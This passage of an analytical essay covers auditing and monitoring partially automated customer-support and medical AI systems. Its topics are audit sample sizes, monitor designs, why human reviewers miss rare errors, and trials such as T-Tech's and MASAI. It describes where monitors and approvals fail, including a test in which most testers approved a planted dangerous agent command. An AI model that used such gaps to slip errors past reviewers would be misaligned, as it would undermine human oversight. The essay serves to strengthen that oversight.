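Suppose the content platform passes the 9,000 posts in one week. A 2% audit finds about three bad posts in a normal week and about six if the error rate doubles. Finding six in one week isn't strong evidence of a doubling, because the audit finds six or more in about 8% of normal weeks. It can also miss a doubling, since it still finds three or fewer about 15% of the time.

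The platform could instead wait until it has audited 540 posts and raise an alarm if 15 or more are bad. This rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and detects a doubling about 80% of the time. How long it takes depends on the size of the audit:

| Share audited | Audited posts per week | Time to audit 540 | Additional bad posts passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 12 weeks | 1,800 |
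| 2% | 180 | 3 weeks | 450 |
| 10% | 900 | About 4 days | 90 |

The rarer the errors, the more reviews it takes to detect them. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they monitor patient care. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven relevant patients and a normal failure rate of 1.25%. The chance of seeing no failures is 92% normally and 84% if the odds of failure double, so the hospital will usually see no failures in either case.

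Many hospitals use a CUSUM chart, which adds points to a running total after each bad outcome, subtracts a little after each good one and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied one to newborn babies with low Apgar scores, a quick measure of health at birth. About 0.6% of babies born to first-time mothers had low scores. If the odds of a low score rose by half, the chart would take 710 births on average to raise an alarm, and it would give a false alarm about once every 1,730 births. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

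#### Getting more from a small audit

An AI judge can check every automated case, and human reviews can correct for its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose the judge flags 4% of all passed posts as bad. Among the 180 audited posts, it flags seven, but human reviewers find three bad ones. The judge's rate is therefore about 2.2 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 1.8%.

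If the judge usually agrees with the reviewers, this estimate varies less than one from the 180 human verdicts alone, so the method detects a real increase sooner. A poor judge makes the method slower but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate above its limit. The method monitors the average error rate since launch, which makes it slow to detect a late increase. If the rate stays at 1.7% for 50 weeks and then rises to 3.3%, the average will have reached only about 1.9% ten weeks later. A company watching for late drift would need to restart the average from time to time.

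The company can also increase its audits as soon as something looks wrong. Cao proves that, if the system uses only earlier review results to decide when to request reviews, the worst-case delay in detecting a problem is the wait for the next review plus the time needed to collect enough evidence. If the company audits every 100th case, a problem that starts just after an audit goes unseen for 99 cases.

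The system can shorten that wait by requesting extra reviews as soon as the inputs change. The alarm still depends only on reviewed cases, so an unusual but harmless week of traffic shouldn't set it off. But harmless changes can create a lot of review work. In Cao's experiments, they led the system to request reviews of nearly every case. The system also needs some regular audits to catch problems like the new card fee, which leave the inputs unchanged.

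#### Watching each slice

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one slice. If the error rate doubles in one of ten equal slices, the overall rate rises only from 1.67% to 1.83%. But if the company divides its 180 weekly audits equally among the slices, each slice gets only 18, and the rule that took three weeks for the whole platform takes 30 weeks for each slice. More slices also mean more false alarms. With ten slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

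A company can audit new, risky or recently changed slices more heavily and use weights to calculate the overall error rate. Someone who changes the card fee could raise the audit rate for card requests on the same day, without waiting for a statistical signal.

T-Tech monitors each slice separately. Borovkov and colleagues list several indicators that can trigger an alarm:

- the estimated share of critical actions that operators would accept
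- how often operators refuse to close a case
- how often they have to repair earlier mistakes
- business measures, including customer satisfaction

T-Tech gets refusals and repairs only while operators still review the end of each case. Once the system closes cases alone, T-Tech loses both signals for the cases that need them most. Random audits of finished sessions could replace them. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that the policy and critic may get worse as automation reaches rarer requests, in ways that overall figures don't reveal.

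When any indicator crosses its limit, the slice automatically returns to copilot mode. This ends the selective feedback, and the number of verdicts rises sharply. If the content platform did the same, it would have 540 reviewed posts in less than half a day, instead of three weeks under a 2% audit.

T-Tech can use fairly sensitive alarms because a false alarm takes some operator time, while a missed one lets errors continue. Returning the slice to automation is slower because it must be retrained and calibrated again.

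## How growing automation changes the reviewers' work

When an alarm sends a slice back to copilot mode, operators have to catch mistakes the system has been making on its own. By then they may not have handled that kind of request for months. Automation changes what people practise and how often they see errors, and both affect how well they review.

In the 1,000-case example, operators who review everything meet a wrong proposal in 8.6% of cases. Once the company automates the most confident 70%, reviewing splits into two different jobs:

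| Job | Cases | Wrong proposals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every case | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% |
| Handling deferred cases | 300 | 70 | 23.3% |
| Auditing automated cases | 700 | 16 | 2.3% |

An audit would cover only a sample of the 700, with about the same share of errors. An operator on deferred cases sees an error in about one case in four and has good reason to look for errors, while an auditor sees about one wrong answer in 44.

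The deferred cases probably take longer too. Suppose an operator needs 4 minutes for a case the system could have handled and 12 for one it defers. Automating 70% of the cases then saves only 44% of the operators' time, and the operators no longer get easy cases between the difficult ones.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and they call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

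Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though the researchers had told them what share to expect. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority of a group is even more likely to miss it.

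Rarity also affects professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers in breast images when 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when 50% did. The conditions also differed in another way, because the clinicians read the 1% set as part of what seemed to be their normal work and the 50% set in an obvious experiment. But one would expect people to take more care with real patients.

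Boredom is one explanation for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to attention drifting from the task.

Frequent targets have the opposite effect. The students in the cell experiments missed fewer cancerous cells as they became more common, but also called more healthy cells cancerous. Operators who handle only deferred cases may similarly catch more errors and override more correct proposals, which would raise both *d* and *f* in the formula for overrides.

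Even when a model is often wrong, reviewers may not be sceptical of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, yet people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

### A test with an AI agent's proposals

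In most of these experiments, people searched images without any AI proposal. The closest test with an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with it and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

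An automatic classifier, which does much the same job as T-Tech's critic, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have let through, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify asking users for fewer approvals. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The company also didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so the test can't show that rarity caused the misses. The decline during sessions could equally come from tiredness or from growing trust in an agent that had done nothing wrong so far.

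Reviewers may not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. An auditor who reads a whole support chat can likewise miss an error that is visible only in the refund ledger.

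When auditors miss errors, they also underestimate the error rate. If the share of errors they catch falls from 90% to 60% while the true error rate rises by half, their estimate stays the same.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument has four main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
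2. Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one.
3. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.
4. Until then, the operator has to watch for rare failures, which even a motivated person can't do well for more than about half an hour. The operator must also judge a system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person.

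She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The first premise holds almost by design under selective automation, because the critic defers low-scoring proposals to a person. But a case that is hard for the model may be easy for a person. For example, a customer may send a photograph that the model can't read but the operator understands at a glance.

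The experiments on rare targets support the fourth premise's claim about attention. Its claim about judging a better system is weaker for audits, because Bainbridge was writing about operators who had to check a computer's decisions in real time. An auditor can wait to see whether the refund arrived or the customer came back.

The third premise applies to T-Tech's fallback. An alarm returns a slice to copilot mode just when the copilot's proposals have become less reliable, and the operators reviewing them are out of practice on that slice. Some may have joined the company after it automated those requests and never handled one. Bainbridge worried similarly about plants that depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation wouldn't have.

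### Whether doctors lose skill

The second premise is the hardest to test, because researchers have to measure people's unaided work before and after automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison from four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the date of the examination determined whether it was on. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

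Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested the extra workload could explain the result. He doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting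 the bowel, which could affect how much they found.

Another reason for caution is that, even with the AI switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors had less time, or the doctors had become less attentive both with and without the AI.

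Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, "skill reallocation", in a letter published under the same title. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and put more effort into other parts of the examination. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

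A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

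The Polish study measured doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. Their trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a drop of about five percentage points.

The Polish design is the closer match for a support centre, where operators keep working beside the automation. The evidence is too weak to predict how much skill they would lose, but it gives the centre a reason to measure from time to time how well operators perform unaided, especially on slices the centre might have to take back.

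### How experience changes approval

As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

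Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, but there are other explanations. Someone asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Turning the prompts off would therefore raise the interruption rate even if the person paid no more attention. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave it up.

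Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. These figures don't measure how many errors went unnoticed, so we can't tell from them whether experienced users oversee the agent better or worse.

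Dropping approvals that catch few problems does little harm. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, as many of T-Tech's overrides did, but people clearly engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands. A support centre could try asking the operator to approve the procedure for a case, such as a refund or a replacement, instead of every message.

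Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action takes effect at once. A programmer can usually undo an edit to a file, but an operator who interrupts after the system has sent a customer the wrong instructions is too late. Any check on messages and payments therefore needs to happen before the system sends them.

### Supervising several sessions at once

Operators who oversee several conversations repeatedly have to step into chats that the system has been running without them. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who had to act sooner would have very little information to work from. Drivers have a milder version of this problem. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, cites research in which people using adaptive cruise control reacted more slowly to hazards.

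The time spent catching up on each chat can limit how many sessions one person can supervise. Suppose an operator has six chats that each defer a step every ten minutes. If reading the chat takes a minute and deciding takes half a minute, the operator is busy for nine minutes out of every ten. When two or three chats defer at the same time, customers wait, and the operator is tempted to approve without reading. Giving the operator the rest of a case after its first deferral would avoid repeated reading, but the operator would do steps that the system could have handled.

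A better display might shorten the reading. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of showing people what an agent had done. With a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. With a new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but the design had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that used the saved time to give each operator more chats would be relying on people's greater confidence.

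### Remedies for reviewers

Planting known errors has some of the best experimental support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which had one. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra screens that all had a T and told the students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of screens with a T to 25%, and the students found more of the original Ts without raising more false alarms. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

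The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind. Planting misspelt names would therefore do little to help auditors notice a misapplied refund rule. Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases was no better for finding cancers than having two people screen each image.

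Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Throughout, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Labellers also saw separate practice images with feedback, and they missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

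In the audit of automated cases, adding 60 cases with planted errors to every 700 real cases would raise the share of cases with errors from 2.3% to 10%. It would also show what share of errors auditors catch, which the company could use to correct its estimates. If auditors report errors in 1.6% of real cases and catch 70% of the planted errors, the true rate is about 2.3%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Telling auditors afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that risk.

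Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the copilot's proposal. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing people a computer's markings at the same time as a breast image with showing the markings only after they had searched the image. Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms. In a support centre, deciding first would take away much of the time a copilot saves, so it makes most sense for audits and actions with serious consequences.

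The evidence for rotating operators through routine cases is weaker. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off, but neither tested it. A centre could get some of the same effect by mixing audit cases into the deferred queue without marking them as audits. With 14 audit cases added to 300 deferred ones, about 22% of the proposals in the queue would still be wrong, so operators would not spend hours seeing almost only correct answers. They might still learn to recognise the routine cases and relax on them.

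Protected review time can mean more time for each case or shorter spells of reviewing. Allowing more time per case has done poorly in experiments. Becker and colleagues report that neither a forced delay before answering nor an eye tracker that showed people where they hadn't looked solved the problem of people missing rare targets. Shorter spells seem more promising, given the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites and the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers, but neither result shows how long a spell should be or whether a break restores attention. A centre could find out by planting errors at different points in a shift and comparing how many its reviewers catch.

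## What trials of partial automation have measured

A company can test how well its reviewers work by planting errors, but it has to compare whole groups of customers to learn whether partial automation saves time without harming customers. T-Tech has made such comparisons three times.

### Operator time in T-Tech's tests

Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned each customer to an old or a new workflow. Both groups therefore contacted the bank in the same weeks with a similar mix of problems, and the same pool of operators took the cases that needed a person. In all three tests, the new workflow was selective automation in which the system could also close cases. The main outcome was operators' active time per customer, counting any session the system finished alone as zero.

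| Old workflow | Customers per group | Length of test | Operator time, old | Operator time, new | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators only | 15,500 | 7 days | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | 39% |
| Scripted chatbot, then operators | 77,000 | 32 days | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | 16% |
| Selective automation, operator confirms every closing | 17,000 | 7 days | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | 20% |

The paper reports the last reduction in time as 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 28%, but its times give a reduction of 20%. T-Tech evidently divided the saving of 37.53 seconds by the new time, which gives 25%, instead of the old time. If it calculated the interval in the same way, the correct range is about 19% to 22%.

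Times from different tests aren't comparable, probably because the tests covered different kinds of request. The scripted chatbot needed 124.67 seconds of operator time, less than the 139.15 seconds selective automation needed in the test against operators alone. But when T-Tech compared the two directly, selective automation needed less time than the chatbot. For a company that already has a decent chatbot, the relevant saving is about 20 seconds per customer, rather than the 88 seconds measured against operators alone.

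The test of final confirmation changed only one part of the workflow, so its time saving has the clearest cause. But some of the 37.53 seconds saved may be time that operators had spent fixing earlier mistakes during the final review. Without that review, those mistakes go uncorrected.

### What counts as an automated session

In the comparison with operators alone, the system completed 45% of sessions without help. Borovkov and colleagues don't report how many of these sessions ended only because the customer stopped replying.

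The automation rate, the share of sessions the system completes alone, can rise when service gets worse. Suppose 100 customers each have one problem. The system ends 50 of the chats alone, but ten of those customers still have the problem and write again the next day. If operators handle the ten new chats, the system has completed 50 of 110 sessions, or 45%. If the system instead gives the ten customers another useless answer and they give up, it has completed 60 of 110, or 55%. In both cases, the system has solved 40 of the 100 problems.

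A drop in operator time per customer is harder to inflate, because a second chat with an operator adds to that time. But neither measure gets worse when a customer gives up. A better measure would count only customers whose problem the system solved alone and who didn't come back with the same problem within, say, 30 days. T-Tech monitors how often customers return and their satisfaction scores for each slice, but the paper doesn't report either for the test groups.

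The system also finished 45% of sessions but saved only 39% of operator time. If we treat each customer as one session, operators spent about 253 seconds on each case that reached them, 11% more than the average when humans handled every case. This is probably because the system finished the shorter cases, though operators may also have needed time to catch up on chats they hadn't been following.

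### Blind scoring and rare errors

To check quality, T-Tech draws 400 random chats a day from each slice. Trained evaluators score each chat from 0 to 100 without knowing which workflow produced it. They use the bank's ordinary form for assessing staff, which deducts points according to the severity of each fault, from misinformation with critical consequences down to filler words. Evaluators who scored the same chats mostly agreed (an intraclass correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

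The average score didn't differ significantly between the groups in any of the tests. This is better evidence than whether operators accepted the actions, because the evaluators hadn't approved the actions themselves and didn't know whether a machine had taken them. But the average can stay about the same even when the number of rare, serious errors changes a lot.

T-Tech planned its samples on the assumption that scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 400 scored chats per group each day for a week, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.6 points between the averages. Suppose that a serious error lowers a chat's score by 80 points, and that such errors occur in 0.5% of chats under the old workflow and 1.5% under the new one. The average would fall by only 0.8 points. The test would detect this drop about one time in six, and a small improvement in grammar and tone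 could cancel it. If all the extra errors were in the 45% of sessions that the system finished alone, the rate of serious errors in those sessions would have risen more than fivefold.

Counting serious errors separately would work much better. In this example, evaluators would find about 14 in one group and 42 in the other, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The form already separates errors with critical consequences from the rest, so T-Tech could publish this count without scoring any more chats. An error that happens once in 10,000 chats would still be too rare to show up.

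The paper is also inconsistent about whether the system may send messages without approval, so it is unclear how many unreviewed messages the scores cover. According to its limitations section, operators approve higher-risk steps and the gains don't reflect unconstrained autonomy. If operators approved every message during the tests, the scores are weak evidence about the quality of messages that nobody checks.

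### Isolating what the system learned from overrides

The tests compare whole workflows, so they can't show how much of the time saved came from learning from overrides. Compared with all-human service, the new workflow had a policy trained on ordinary logs, automatic handling of non-critical clicks, training on corrections and a critic. A policy that only imitated the logs, and acted alone when its confidence was high, might have saved much of that time.

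T-Tech's results on past data don't settle the question, because the accuracy gains from corrections and from the critic can't be converted into seconds of operator time.

A trial could answer the question by assigning customers at random to four versions of the system:

| Version | Policy's training data | Signal for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary logs | Policy's own confidence |
| B | Ordinary logs | Critic |
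| C | Ordinary logs and corrections | Policy's own confidence |
| D | Ordinary logs and corrections | Critic |

Comparing A with B would show the gain from the critic, and comparing A with C would show the gain from the corrections. Version D would show whether the two gains add up or overlap. Versions A and B should receive extra ordinary examples in place of the corrections. Otherwise, C and D might do better just because they had more data.

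The company would also have to set each version's threshold so that all versions had the same selective error rate on independently checked cases. Otherwise, an error-prone version could save the most time by acting alone more often. Random audits during the trial would show whether the error rates had stayed equal.

Serious errors determine how large the trial has to be. If they affect 0.5% of customers and the two versions are equally safe, each group needs about 19,000 customers for an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval will rule out a 50% increase. That is slightly more than in T-Tech's one-week tests. Ruling out a 20% increase takes about 95,000 per group. That is too many chats to score by hand, so the company would need to use records of what happened to the customers afterwards.

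### A trial that waited for later diagnoses

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, used later diagnoses in this way. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of the women received the standard service, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, 2023).

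At least one human still read every examination, so coverage, meaning cases that no human reviewed, was zero. The AI also didn't learn from radiologists' decisions during the trial. The trial is relevant to a support centre because of how the researchers measured harm after reducing human review.

Radiologists were shown the AI's score to help them raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were meant to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves.

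Radiologists often disagreed with the AI. It rated 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women examined for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
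| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The percentage of time saved would be smaller if the remaining readings took longer.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more of them with AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a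 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, just within the limit of 1.20. If there had been 93 interval cancers in both groups, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.3 and the trial would have exceeded the limit, even with more than 100,000 women.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That difference wasn't statistically significant. What the trial established is that any increase was probably smaller than 20%.

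Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 more cancers in total. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so unless the difference is due to chance, the AI probably helped find some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up period or never caused harm. Finding harmless cancers is known as overdiagnosis, and treating them is itself a harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive form of early cancer in the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial's analyses didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

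A much larger trial under way in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it also counts interval cancers, it could give a far more precise answer.

### Reviewers' agreement and later outcomes

T-Tech and the Swedish researchers both tested whether a service could use less human review, but they measured safety very differently.

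| | T-Tech's tests | Swedish screening trial |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of error | Evaluators' scores for the chat | Cancers diagnosed after a clear result |
| Time covered | 7 or 32 days | At least two years after screening |
| Limit on harm set in advance | None reported | At most 20% more interval cancers |
| Severity of error | Deducted from one total score | Type and size of each cancer |

T-Tech's threshold and quality scores both depend on agreement with staff. The threshold is based on whether operators would accept an action, and the scores on whether evaluators think the operator or the system followed procedure. Pinterest's miss rate for PinSieve also depends on reviewers' verdicts. If operators and evaluators all learned the same outdated refund rule, a message that applies it will pass every check, and nobody will notice the mistake until the refund fails to arrive. In radiology,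 a later diagnosis provides a check that doesn't depend on whether the radiologist read the original image correctly.

Later outcomes are also an imperfect measure, because many bad ones aren't anyone's mistake. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. If a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were visible earlier, halving those misses would lower the total by only about 12%. Bank customers likewise return for many reasons besides a bad answer. Random assignment makes these other causes about equally common in both groups, but a trial needs many people to detect the remaining difference.

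The Swedish researchers also checked whether the most serious errors had become more common. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so they don't prove an improvement, but none of them suggests that harm became more severe while the total stayed similar. A bank could also sort its errors by severity, separating money sent to the wrong account from a late reply.

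T-Tech's one-week tests were too short to measure many outcomes. A customer who wrote on the last day had almost no time to come back, and wrong advice about a disputed charge might not cause trouble for months. The tests also couldn't show whether operators lose skill, especially since the same operators were still handling the human-only group's cases unaided.

Waiting two years isn't practical for a support copilot either. The Swedish researchers published their main result more than three years after the last woman joined, and in that time T-Tech would have replaced its policy and critic many times. But the Swedish trial also had an early safety check, after about 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers would have considered the AI-supported method unsafe if it had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women, and it had found 6.1. A bank could similarly use operators' verdicts to adjust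 the threshold from day to day, check returns and reversed transactions after 30 days before expanding automation, and follow slower outcomes such as disputes for as long as they take.
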